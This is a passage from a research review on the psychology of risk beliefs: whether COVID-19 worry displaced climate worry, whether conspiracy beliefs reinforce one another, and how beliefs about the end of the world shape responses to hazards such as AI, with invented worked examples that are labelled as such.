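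The Norwegian results look more favourable to the hypothesis at first. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, followed 7,998 people from January 2020, before anyone had detected the virus in Norway, to January 2021. Average worry about climate change fell slightly, from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, in the full samples, which include people who answered only once.

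But a national average can fall for many reasons. If worry about the virus had displaced worry about the climate, climate worry should have fallen most among the people most worried about infection. Gregersen and colleagues found no such relationship in a subsample of 2,065, where the correlation between worrying that a relative would be infected and the change in climate worry was only 0.03. The differences between age groups don't fit displacement either. Climate worry fell among people born before 1980 but did not clearly change among younger people, who were about as worried about the virus as most older people were.

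Neither panel is a perfect test. The British questions were about how serious climate change is, and people can worry less about a problem while still thinking it serious. The Norwegian question was about worry, but Norway had few deaths and its people were not very worried about infection, so the virus may not have used up much of their pool of worry. Still, if a pandemic displaced so little worry about the climate, either the pool is large or climate worry is hard to displace.

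### Differences between people and changes within a person

In the Norwegian panel, people who worried more about infection also worried somewhat more about climate change, with a correlation of about 0.2. This is compatible with the finite pool hypothesis, which is about how each person's worries change over time. Anxious people could worry more than calm people about everything, even if each person worried less about one threat when they worried more about another.

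Suppose three people rate their worry from 0 to 10 before and after a month of alarming news about AI. These numbers are invented.

| | AI, before | AI, after | Climate, before | Climate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Carla | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

In the second survey, taken after the news, worry about AI and worry about the climate correlate at 0.87. Carla worries a lot about both, and Ana worries little about either. But the three people's worry about AI had risen by 2, 1 and 3 points, while their worry about the climate had changed by −1, 0 and −2. The more a person's worry about AI rose, the more their worry about the climate fell, so the changes correlate at −1. The second survey alone would therefore suggest that worries rise together, even though the changes in each person's worries fit a finite pool.

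This can happen because the covariance in a single survey has two parts. If each person's worry is their usual level plus a temporary departure from it, and the departures are unrelated to the usual levels, then

Cov(AI, climate) = Cov(usual levels) + Cov(departures).

The first part can be large and positive while the second is negative, so worries can cluster in a one-off poll even if they crowd one another out. Only repeated measurements of the same people can show whether crowding out happens. The Norwegian panel comes close to separating the two parts. Hardly anyone there could have worried much about infection in January 2020, so a person's worry a year later is a fair measure of how much it had grown. The two worries correlated at about 0.2 across people, but growth in worry about infection had almost no relationship with change in the other worry.

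Sisco and colleagues think one worry may even increase another. In about 15,000 survey responses they collected in six cities in the United States, Italy and China between December 2019 and August 2020, worry about climate change rose as COVID-19 cases did, though a tenfold increase in daily cases was associated with a rise of only a few hundredths of a point. In a 2020 conference poster, Sisco and colleagues report that people whose worry about COVID-19 had increased were also more worried about the climate, and conclude that "worry begets worry". But this compares the increase in one worry with the level of the other. Anxious people may have reacted more strongly to the virus and been worried about the climate all along, without either worry affecting the other.

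An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the new worry at random. Ekinci and van Lange randomly assigned 402 British adults to read either a bleak article about COVID-19 or a history of doors. On a scale from 0 to 100, anxiety averaged 47 in the first group and 36 in the second. Everyone then decided how much of a possible £10 bonus to give to a charity working against climate change. Those who had read about the virus gave about 5 pence more, with a 95% confidence interval from 56 pence less to 65 pence more. The groups' intentions to act for the environment did not differ either. A second experiment with 400 people found no effect on willingness to help refugees. Neither experiment measured worry about the climate itself, so crowding out or generalization may have changed that worry, but not enough to produce a detectable difference in what people did.

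In the first experiment, people who felt closer to the pandemic gave more to the climate charity. Ekinci and van Lange see this as a hint of affect generalization. But the experiment did not randomly assign how close people felt to the pandemic, so the pattern could also arise because some people care more about both problems.

### Worry and attention

Attention to climate change fell sharply during the pandemic, unlike worry about it. For *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (2022), Spisak, State and colleagues examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020, then briefly recovered during that autumn's record wildfires. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, even though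 their panel's beliefs barely changed. The increase in pandemic tweets does not explain this drop by itself, because tweets containing "covid" made up only about 1.5% of the total.

The strongest evidence for displacement also comes from Twitter. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) gives yearly totals from a study by the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh. Tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, even though Twitter had more users by then. Their study, *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022), found fewer such tweets when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) found the same decline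 in fear across nearly 24 million posts. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weaker in the next two years.

Smirnov and Hsieh take the calmer tone as evidence that worry declined, but different people may have been tweeting about climate change on days with many deaths. If frightened users switched to the virus while scientists and campaign groups kept posting as usual, the average climate tweet would become calmer without anyone becoming less afraid of climate change.

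Surveys and tweets also measure different things. A survey question about climate change reminds people of it, and a worry they haven't thought about for weeks may return in full. A tweet shows what someone raised without being asked. Both kinds of evidence make sense if the pandemic pushed climate change out of people's thoughts and conversations but left them just as worried when reminded of it. Sisco and colleagues similarly concluded in 2023 that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

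*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* is a partial exception. It found that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk in 2022 than in 2018–2019, but it surveyed different people each time, first face to face and then online, so it cannot show that anyone's view changed.

### What to expect when people worry more about AI

None of these studies raised people's concern about AI, so their implications for AI are an inference. The best guess is that making people more concerned about AI will leave their concern about other dangers roughly unchanged. In the two panels, a pandemic that shut down whole countries lowered average worry about climate change by at most about a tenth of a point, and a campaign about AI would be a much smaller shock. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on AI harms also support this guess, since warnings that AI could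 end humanity did not make people less concerned about its immediate harms.

People who worry more about one danger may have good reason to worry more about a connected one. In the six-city surveys, worry about jobs and the economy rose about six times as steeply with COVID-19 cases as worry about the climate did, presumably because the pandemic threatened people's jobs. Someone who learns that AI could help to design a virus also has a reason to worry more about pandemics. If their worry about asteroids rises too, mood is a plausible cause, and asking them again a week later would show whether the increase lasts.

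Risks are more likely to compete for attention than for worry. News coverage and legislators' time are limited, so a month of headlines about AI could mean fewer about the climate, even if the public remains equally worried about both. The possibility that another crisis will displace AI may matter more to people who warn about AI risk. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change remained a concern during the pandemic because years of familiarity had made it a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. AI risk is a newer concern, so the next war or pandemic might displace it more easily.

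## Do conspiracy beliefs support one another?

People who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, but any effect of one belief on another seems to be small. Researchers have studied this pattern since the 1990s, and many explain it as a monological belief system, in which each belief serves as evidence for the rest. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the popular image of a "rabbit hole" suggests. If the explanation were right, and catastrophe beliefs worked the same way, persuading people that AI is dangerous might make them more willing to believe in every other disaster.

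### Ten theories in New Jersey

In April 1992, students telephoned 348 residents of southwestern New Jersey and asked about ten alleged conspiracies. *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (Goertzel, 1994) gives their answers and the correlation between each pair of beliefs. The averages in the last column are calculated from those correlations.

| Alleged conspiracy | Thought it likely or true | Average correlation with the other nine |
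|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy killed President Kennedy | 69% | 0.15 |
| Reagan and Bush delayed the release of hostages in Iran | 55% | 0.24 |
| The Japanese are plotting to destroy the American economy | 46% | 0.19 |
| The FBI had a part in killing Martin Luther King | 42% | 0.31 |
| The Air Force is hiding evidence of flying saucers | 41% | 0.16 |
| Anita Hill joined a plot against Judge Clarence Thomas | 32% | 0.22 |
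| The government put drugs into inner cities | 21% | 0.36 |
| A government laboratory created the AIDS virus | 15% | 0.38 |
| The government spread AIDS among gay people | 11% | 0.38 |
| The government spread AIDS among black people | 10% | 0.39 |

All 45 correlations among the ten beliefs were positive. They averaged 0.28 and ranged from 0.03 (flying saucers and the Japanese plot) to 0.78 (the last two AIDS theories). Much of the clustering came from overlapping claims. The three AIDS theories and the one about drugs all accuse the government of deliberately harming its citizens, and their correlations with one another averaged 0.63. The other 39 correlations averaged 0.23.

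Race explains some of the clustering. Among black respondents, 62% thought the government had put drugs into black communities, about three times the share in the whole sample. But the beliefs also clustered among white respondents alone, where a single factor accounted for 32.5% of the variance, compared with 37.8% in the whole sample.

Acquiescence could also have contributed, since nine of the ten questions asked whether a statement was true. The Kennedy question, which instead offered a choice between a conspiracy and a lone gunman, had the lowest average correlation with the others. But the flying saucer question used the standard format and correlated almost as weakly, so the wording may not explain the low figure for Kennedy.

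Ted Goertzel took the term "monological" from a mathematical model by Benjamin Goertzel, which distinguishes belief systems that respond to their surroundings from those that "speak only to themselves". A monological thinker who hears a new theory points to all the other conspiracies instead of looking for facts about the case. The survey could not show that anyone reasoned this way. Ted Goertzel acknowledged that a full test would need to measure beliefs repeatedly to see whether a change in one changes another.

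The survey also supports a different explanation, that a bleak outlook might lead people to accept several theories separately, without using any of them as evidence for another. People who believed more of the theories tended to score higher on a short scale of what sociologists call anomia (a correlation of 0.43). The scale measured agreement that life was getting worse for the average person, that officials did not care, and that it was hardly fair to bring a child into today's world. The last item is close to a catastrophe belief, so general pessimism about the future could also connect conspiracy beliefs with catastrophe beliefs.

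### An invented plot and two impossible ones

*Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Belief Systems* (Hagen, 2018) details two later findings that made the monological explanation famous. In 2011, the psychologist Viren Swami and colleagues made up a conspiracy theory about the success of the energy drink Red Bull and asked people about it. Those who believed existing conspiracy theories found the invented one more credible. In the same research, belief in other conspiracy theories was the best predictor of belief in theories about the London bombings of 7 July 2005.

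In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton had 137 people rate their agreement with statements about the death of Princess Diana from 1 to 7. People who agreed more strongly that a rogue cell of the British secret service killed her also tended to agree more strongly that she faked her own death. In a second study, 102 people rated two theories about Osama bin Laden. Those who found it more believable that he was already dead when American forces raided his compound also tended to find it more believable that he was still alive.

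These beliefs could hardly be evidence for each other. Wood, Douglas and Sutton proposed that both drew support from a more general belief that the authorities deceive the public, and in the second study, belief in an official cover-up statistically accounted for the whole correlation. Journalists and scholars, including the legal theorist Cass Sunstein, simplified this to the claim that conspiracy theorists believe the same person is both dead and alive.

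The data never showed that. The average rating for the theory that Diana faked her death was 1.52, barely above the minimum of 1. At that average, at most 13% of participants could have rated it 5 or higher, and only if everyone else had answered 1. Most of the variation was between people who rejected the theory completely and people who rejected it a little less firmly.

### How people who reject both theories create the correlation

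Suppose 100 people rate their belief in the murder theory and the faked-death theory from 1 to 7. Eighty believe that Diana died in a car accident and answer 1 to both. Ten answer 6 for murder and 3 for a faked death, and the other ten answer 3 for murder and 6 for a faked death. Nobody firmly believes both theories. The correlation between the ratings is still about +0.63 across all 100 people, even though it is −1 among the 20 who doubt the accident, since whoever rates one theory higher rates the other lower.

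The positive correlation comes from the gap between the two groups. The suspicious people average 4.5 on each question and the other 80 average 1, which contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 3.5² = 1.96 to the covariance. The disagreement among the suspicious people contributes 0.2 × (−2.25) = −0.45. The total covariance is therefore 1.51. Dividing it by 2.41, the variance of either answer, gives a correlation of 0.63.

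To find out whether real data look like this, van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, asked 7,641 adults in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States about pairs of contradictory theories. They also asked whether people believed the official account of each event. Combining 28 comparisons from four studies, they found these correlations between contradictory theories:

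| Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| Those who believed the official account | 0.43 |
| Those who rejected it | −0.13 |
| Those who rejected it, for theories that make a person both dead and alive | −0.25 |

These studies therefore replicated Wood, Douglas and Sutton's result but did not support their interpretation of it. The overall correlation was positive mainly because people who believe the official account reject both alternatives. In the British study, the 224 people who rejected the official account of Diana's death gave the theory that she faked her death an average of 1.31 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.68 for the theory that the government killed her. The order of the questions doesn't explain the result, because the fourth study asked about the official account last and found no positive correlation among people who rejected it.

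In one exception, Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change tended to give similar answers to the claims that it does not exist and that it exists but humans do not cause it (0.33). People may use both answers to express their rejection of climate science, without having decided which claim is true.

Splitting the sample in this way also lowers the correlation. People who reject the car accident must think something else happened, so those who also reject murder are more likely than usual to accept another theory. The negative correlation therefore doesn't rule out a general readiness to suspect plots. But it does show that, among the people the original study seemed to describe, those who believed one theory weren't more likely to believe a contradictory one.

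For *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* (2019), Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković surveyed 252 Serbian speakers and interviewed those who gave contradictory answers. Some seemed to treat the theories as possible versions of events, while others seemed to keep what they saw as the core of each story and play down the rest. Beliefs in two theories were positively correlated when both could conceivably be true, and uncorrelated or negatively correlated when they could not.

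### Are conspiracy theorists incoherent after all?

Other researchers think correlation is the wrong test of consistency. Cruz, Miani and Lewandowsky, in *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Are More Often Incoherent*, treat each pair of theories as logical contraries, which can both be false but cannot both be true. A coherent person's probabilities for the two therefore add up to no more than 1. They measure incoherence as the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent pair of probabilities. In data from eight studies with 8,590 participants, people who believed more in conspiracy theories were incoherent more often and by a larger amount. *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, which covers the same number of studies and participants, reports that about 40% of people high in conspiracy mentality endorsed incompatible theories at least once. For the strongest believers, the probability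 of being incoherent was 91%.

The 20 suspicious people in the example above show how this can fit with a negative correlation. If 1 means a probability of 0 and 7 means a probability of 1, their ratings of 6 and 3 become 0.83 and 0.33. These add up to 1.17, so all 20 are slightly incoherent, even though none of them firmly believes that Diana is both dead and alive.

But the result is partly built into this measure. Someone who gives both theories a low rating cannot be incoherent, however carelessly they think, while someone who finds several theories plausible can easily exceed the limit. The measure also treats ratings as probabilities, but many people would say they "slightly agree" with each of two rival explanations without meaning that each is more likely than not. The reanalysis provides good evidence that strong believers often give answers that cannot all be right, but not that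 one belief led them to the other.

### One shared trait or a network of beliefs?

The correlations could come from a latent factor, such as a general readiness to believe in conspiracies, or from a belief network, in which the beliefs support one another. Williams, Marques and colleagues (2022), in *Why are beliefs in different conspiracy theories positively correlated across individuals?*, compared these explanations using 1,553 American adults' answers to an adapted version of the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory, a standard questionnaire.

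In a model with one latent factor, each person's answer to question i is

xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ.

Here θ is the person's general readiness to believe, λᵢ is how strongly θ affects belief i, and εᵢ covers everything specific to that belief. In this model, the beliefs don't directly affect one another. A network model has no θ, and each belief depends directly on the beliefs linked to it.

The two models differ in how beliefs correlate when researchers hold the other beliefs constant. Suppose three beliefs all correlate at 0.5 because of one latent factor. Holding the third constant reduces the correlation between the first two only to 0.33, because the third measures the factor imperfectly. Suppose instead that the beliefs form a chain, with the first linked to the second and the second to the third, each at 0.5. The first and third then correlate at 0.25, but holding the second constant removes this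 correlation. A network with missing links will contain many such pairs, while a one-factor model contains none.

Williams and colleagues used a test based on such differences and also checked how well each model reproduced the relationships between the answers. The network model did better on both, by criteria they had set in advance.

This is good evidence against a single latent factor, but weaker evidence that the beliefs influence one another. Two or three separate traits could also make a one-factor model fit badly. Kruis and Maris showed that a network in which every belief supports every other equally is mathematically equivalent to a latent factor, so the test can only detect networks with gaps or uneven links. Since each participant answered only once, the comparison also cannot show which beliefs came first.

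### Following the same people for a year

Williams, Marques and colleagues then ran the kind of study that Goertzel had called for. In *Does Developing a Belief in One Conspiracy Theory…* (2025), they surveyed 498 people in New Zealand and Australia every month for seven months, and 978 people there and in the United Kingdom for 13 months. Their model first estimates each person's usual level of belief in every theory. It then asks whether someone who believes one theory more than they usually do will believe another more than usual a month later. In simplified form,

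next month's departure in B = a × this month's departure in B + b × this month's departure in A.

If conspiracy beliefs form a monological system, b should be positive. The model compares people with their own usual levels, so stable differences between people, such as a trusting or suspicious temperament, cannot produce a positive b.

The average b was positive but very small in both studies. Dolan (2025), in *New research supports the “rabbit hole” model of conspiratorial thinking*, puts the typical effect at a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale. If b is 0.03, a person who moves one point towards accepting one theory will move 0.03 points towards accepting each of the others a month later. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 90 effects in the first study was statistically significant, and only one effect in the second study was. The researchers had agreed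 beforehand that even one significant negative effect would count against their hypothesis, and they found none. Williams told Dolan that developing one belief probably does make others more likely, "but only very slightly".

Even this claim may be too strong. *Inconclusive evidence for causal effects between beliefs in conspiracy theories* analysed the same data with the original model and two other kinds. Depending on the model, belief in one theory seemed to increase later belief in others, decrease it or have no effect. An event such as a political scandal could also change several beliefs at slightly different times, which would look like one belief affecting another.

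People's beliefs also changed little over time. *Investigating the Stability of Conspiracy Mentality versus Specific Conspiracy Belief* (Bale, 2026) analysed 25 monthly surveys of 986 people in the same three countries. About 96% of the variation in belief in specific theories was between people, and 4% came from changes within a person over the two years. For conspiracy mentality, the split was 91% to 9%. Few people can have been adopting one theory after another during that time. But the clusters might have formed years earlier, when people first adopted the beliefs, and a settled network of mutually supporting beliefs would look as stable as a trait.

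An earlier study reached a more dramatic conclusion with a weaker method. *COVID-19 conspiracy theories could be a 'gateway' to belief in more conspiracies* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that Americans who believed more strongly in COVID-19 conspiracy theories later believed more strongly that fraud had decided the 2020 election. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for people's initial tendency to believe in conspiracies. But questionnaires measure that tendency imperfectly, so the adjustment won't remove all of its influence. Party loyalty could also have made some people receptive to both claims.

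### More than one dimension

People's answers about conspiracy theories do not fit well on a single scale from trusting to suspicious. They should fit fairly well if every conspiracy belief supported every other, or if one trait caused them all. *Do Conspiracy Beliefs Form a Belief System?* (Enders, Uscinski and colleagues, 2021) analyzes answers about 27 theories from two surveys of about 2,000 Americans each, conducted in March and October 2020. It uses multidimensional scaling, which places beliefs on a map so that those with similar answers lie close together. The method gives a misfit score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually consider a score below 0.10 good. For the 20 theories in the first survey, the misfit was 0.246 with one dimension, 0.074 with two and 0.051 with three.

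One of the two dimensions was political, running from theories that Donald Trump colluded with Russia to theories that Barack Obama faked his citizenship. The second was associated with narcissism, psychopathy, acceptance of political violence and a habit of spreading false information online. The two dimensions were almost unrelated, so knowing that someone believes the worst of the opposing party does little to predict whether they have these antisocial traits.

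The second dimension may be partly an artefact. Distances on the map depend on how much people's answers differ between theories, so a popular theory and an unpopular one will be far apart even if the same people tend to favour both. The two least popular theories, that the government stages school shootings (17%) and that the number of Jews killed by the Nazis has been deliberately exaggerated (15%), were also the most closely associated with antisocial traits. Respondents who agree with everything, or answer as a joke, would also make up a larger share of the people who endorse rare beliefs and admit to unpleasant traits than of respondents overall.

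Enders and colleagues conclude that political identity and personality organise much of what looks like a self-supporting system of beliefs, and some of those traits must have formed before the beliefs did. But they found that a general tendency towards conspiracy thinking predicted belief in all six groups of theories. The best description is probably a weak general tendency combined with stronger links between theories on similar subjects or with the same villains.

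The political scientist Joanne Miller, in *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?* (2020), lists several motives that the pandemic activated: conspiratorial thinking, a tendency to deny official accounts, party loyalty, and feelings of uncertainty and powerlessness. Any of these, alone or together, could raise belief in several COVID-19 theories at once. Van Prooijen and colleagues count Miller's study among those that replicated the correlation between belief in contradictory theories, so it is open to the same objection, that people who reject all the theories may account for much of the correlation.

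### When one plot is evidence for another

Hagen objects to the word "monological" for a different reason. Everyone uses some beliefs as evidence for others, and usually they should. People who believed that al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in Africa had reason to suspect it of the attacks of September 11. Similarly, someone who knows that officials have run secret programmes against their own citizens has reason to take the next accusation more seriously. Goertzel's own example works this way. Between 1932 and 1972, American health officials left black men in Tuskegee with untreated syphilis to study the disease. African Americans who knew this had more reason than others to suspect that the government was behind AIDS, even though it was not.

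Participants in the Red Bull study knew nothing about the supposed plot, so they could only judge whether companies do that kind of thing. If the researchers had chosen a real but obscure plot, the suspicious participants would have judged it more accurately. Hagen cites later work by Wood in which people who rejected speculative conspiracy theories were also more likely to reject documented ones, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments. Hagen also quotes Lee Basham, another critic of *Dead and Alive*, who compares its findings to suspicions about where lost keys might be. A person can reasonably suspect that the keys are in the front door and also suspect that they are in the kitchen, without believing that they are in both places.

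A small calculation shows how far this kind of reasoning can go. Suppose someone is undecided between two views of the government. If it is fairly honest, 5% of suspected plots are real, and if it is deceitful, 30% are. They think each view equally likely, so they give a new accusation a probability of 17.5%. Then they learn that one suspected plot was real. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the government is deceitful rises to

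0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%,

and the probability of the next accusation rises to about 26%. A second confirmed plot takes it to about 29%. But however many plots are confirmed, it can never exceed 30%, because even a deceitful government is innocent of most accusations. Going further requires evidence about the particular case.

The same calculation shows that such reasoning fails when people count unconfirmed plots as evidence. If someone accepts a second theory only because the first plot was confirmed, and then treats that theory as another confirmation, they have counted the same evidence twice. A set of beliefs that grows this way can seem better supported with each addition, without any new evidence.

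Psychologists have accepted some of this criticism. Hagen notes that Sutton and Douglas, who co-wrote *Dead and Alive*, came to see problems in Goertzel's account. Goertzel had already conceded that some conspiracies are real and that the reasoning behind a belief is what matters. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* adds that most research tests only implausible theories, so a link with poor reasoning is unsurprising. But researchers such as Cruz and colleagues maintain that believers depart from the rules of probability more often than other people do. *Bayesian Belief Protection* defends believers, arguing that it can be rational to keep a core conspiracy belief when other assumptions can account for the contrary evidence.

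Hagen is right that a correlation cannot show whether people are reasoning soundly or double counting, since both lead people who accept one theory to accept more. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask people why they believe each theory and see whether they cite facts about the case or only the other theories.

### From plots to hazards

The warning about people who reject everything also applies to catastrophe beliefs. In YouGov's poll about nine causes of human extinction, people who gave the same answer for every cause could alone produce a correlation of 0.27 between concern about AI and concern about pandemics. Leaving out the 17% who were concerned about none of the nine would reduce this to 0.09. If such blanket answers explain the correlation, most of it comes from people who dismiss both dangers, and very little from people who fear everything. Studies of clustering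 should therefore report the correlation with and without the people who reject every item.

A government's failure to control one dangerous technology is some evidence that it will fail to control another. As with plots, such precedents can raise the probability only so far, and the rest of the case for AI risk has to come from facts about AI.

Contradiction is a much smaller problem for catastrophe beliefs than for conspiracy beliefs. A pandemic this century does not rule out a nuclear war, so a person can consistently fear both. Extinction can happen only once, so the probabilities of its possible causes cannot add up to more than 100%, but this matters only to people who give very high estimates. The experts' median estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are far below that limit.

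The belief that powerful people are deceiving the public seems to connect many conspiracy theories, because anyone who holds it has a reason to believe many of them at once. It is not a reason to expect many disasters, because an asteroid has no motive and the case for AI existential risk does not require anyone to lie.

Distrust can lead people to opposite conclusions about the same hazard. *Denialist vs. warmist climate change conspiracy beliefs* (de Gourville, Douglas and Sutton, 2025) compared theories that scientists and politicians exaggerate climate change with theories that industry suppresses the evidence for it. Across four studies, the two kinds of belief had only a weak and unstable positive correlation. Both were associated with general conspiracy beliefs, but people who believed climate change was exaggerated tended to deny that humans cause it, while people who believed the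 evidence was suppressed tended to accept that humans do. Suspicion of AI companies could divide people in the same way. Some might think the companies hide how dangerous their systems are, and others that they exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful.

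## Does it matter how people think the world will end?

Two people can both expect the world to end soon and disagree about whether anyone should try to prevent it. The best evidence comes from Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*. They ran six pilot studies with 2,079 people, registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, and then surveyed 1,409 American adults. People's responses to dangers such as nuclear war and AI varied with how soon they expected the end, what they thought would cause it and whether they welcomed it.

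### How many people expect the end?

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. In an earlier poll of 1,600 people by LifeWay Research, part of a Christian publisher, only 11% thought so, according to ChurchLeaders' *Most Don't Expect Doomsday Any Time Soon*. Belief may have grown, but the samples also differ. Billet and colleagues recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, and that mix may not match the country's.

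More people say that the end times have already begun. In 2022, 39% of US adults told Pew that humanity is living in the end times, and 58% said it is not (Diamant 2022, *About four-in-ten U.S. adults*). In *Why is JD Vance Talking about the End Times?*, the political scientists Neiheisel and Djupe (2026) report that fewer people agreed that we are now entering the prophesied End Times, 33% in 2021 and 29% in 2023. Someone can believe this without expecting to see the end, since the end times might last for centuries.

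Some people who give these answers may not believe them enough to act on them. In a worldwide Ipsos poll in May 2012, one person in seven said the end of the world was near, and 8% said it would come that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) points out that few people seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay, and concludes that these respondents did not really believe it. But Neiheisel and Djupe have found that people with apocalyptic beliefs are more likely to prepare for disaster and hoard guns.

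Age predicted these beliefs better than most other characteristics. Younger people in the main survey generally held stronger beliefs about the end than older people, except among evangelical Protestants and Muslims. In YouGov's poll, younger people were also more concerned than older people about most causes of extinction. Felton quotes the finding that political orientation and socioeconomic status each explained less than 6% of the variation in beliefs about the end, and gender and ethnicity each less than 2%.

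### Measuring five features of the end

Most earlier research measured only whether people thought the end was near, but people mean different things by "the end". Billet told the German broadcaster DW in *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and others the destruction of the Earth by a comet or solar flare. Still others mean a transformation that leads to utopia, which would not be a catastrophe belief.

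The End of World Beliefs Scale gives each person five scores. It has 25 items, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). The scale scores human and divine causes separately because people can believe in both. Neiheisel and Djupe describe an interview in which the US vice president, JD Vance, accepted that a leader's actions might hasten the end times. Vance also said that the end times might be months or thousands of years away, and that "we've got a lot of work to do right now".

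After completing the scale, each participant in the main survey read about one of five categories of risk, which the researchers took from the World Economic Forum and assigned at random:

- economic, such as a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains
- environmental, such as natural disasters or a failure to limit climate change
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war or the collapse of states
- societal, such as a pandemic or the erosion of social cohesion
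- technological, such as AI or disinformation

Participants then rated how severe the risk was, how willing they were to tolerate its harms, and how strongly they would support extreme action against it. The extreme actions were spending 10% of US GDP on the problem (roughly $3 trillion a year), imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order.

Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential*, hazards, UC Irvine and StudyFinds describe the following patterns.

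| Feature | Question it answers | People with higher scores tended to |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How soon will the end come? | see the risk as more severe; support extreme action more |
| Human cause | Will people bring it about? | see the risk as more severe; support extreme action more |
| Divine cause | Will a supernatural force bring it about? | support extreme action less |
| Personal control | How much can I influence it? | tolerate the risk more; support extreme action more |
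| Emotional valence | Will it ultimately be good? | tolerate the risk more; support extreme action more |

### Why the same expectation can lead to different responses

On average, people in the survey who thought the world would end soon, or that humans would cause the end, supported extreme action more. Billet says some previous research had suggested the opposite, on the theory that people who think the end is near have shorter time horizons and so stop caring about the world's problems. The survey result also fits poorly with Billet's own comment, in the UC Irvine release, that dread of a climate apocalypse undermines young people's motivation to tackle climate change, though dread may have that effect on some people.

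A belief in divine causes went the other way. Billet's explanation is that people who think the end is in God's hands see less reason to accept costly measures to prevent it. Suppose that support for extreme action, in standard deviations from the average, is

0.3 × closeness + 0.2 × human cause − 0.3 × divine cause.

These weights are invented, and each feature is also measured in standard deviations. Erik and Dina both score 1 on closeness. Erik blames people and not God, and so scores 1 on human cause and −1 on divine cause. Erik's support is therefore 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8, well above average. Dina's scores on the two causes are the reverse, so Dina's support is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.2, slightly below average. A poll that asked only whether the end is near would put them in the same group. After a warning about AI, Erik might demand action while Dina might see little point in it, although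 the study did not test how people respond to warnings.

The result for divine causes is also narrower than it sounds. UC Irvine says people who believe in a divinely controlled end are less likely to support "preventive measures", but those measures included martial law and revolution. A person can oppose both and still want strict safety rules for AI companies. Research on climate attitudes is another reason for caution. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes the evidence linking end-times beliefs to those attitudes as mixed, and cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse as a possible renewal, not simply as destruction.

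### How strong are the links?

StudyFinds reports that beliefs about the end of the world explained about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and about 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Those shares correspond to correlations of about 0.39 and 0.40. If the scores follow bell curves, we could use these beliefs to guess which of two randomly chosen participants saw their assigned risk as more severe, and we would be right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is a fairly strong link for a survey of attitudes, but many people could still respond differently from others with the same beliefs.

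StudyFinds contrasts the 15% with a figure of less than 6% for political conservatism. The comparison is misleading because the smaller figure measures how well politics predicts beliefs about the end of the world, not responses to risk. A fair comparison would put both predictors in the same model. According to StudyFinds, the researchers did this, also including people's cultural worldviews, experience of the risk and community norms, and found that beliefs about the end were consistently among the strongest predictors.

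Conspiratorial thinking does not seem to explain the results either. Petrova reports that the features of people's beliefs still predicted their responses after the researchers adjusted for conspiratorial thinking, religious fundamentalism, neuroticism and conservatism, though such adjustments are never complete. StudyFinds reports that the scale measures something distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death.

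### Why would people who welcome the end want extreme action?

People who thought the end would ultimately be good tolerated more risk, but they also supported extreme action more. The researchers found this puzzling, and the pattern remained after they adjusted for fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. Billet suggested to DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. That could explain why they tolerate risk, but not why they support extreme action against it.

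The choice of measures may partly explain this. Someone who thinks the present order must collapse before a better one can begin might support overthrowing it even if that didn't reduce the risk. If so, welcoming the end should predict support for revolution much better than support for spending. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with most statements, could also play a part, because it would make people appear both to welcome the end and to favour extreme action. But it would not explain why people who agreed more strongly that the end would have divine causes supported extreme action less.

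Older experiments suggest one reason some people can accept the end calmly. *It's the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016) reports five studies of belief in an immortal soul. In the first two, firm believers resisted an article predicting the end of humanity less than nonbelievers did. The researchers concluded that the belief protects people psychologically from that threat, presumably because they expect to survive it in some form.

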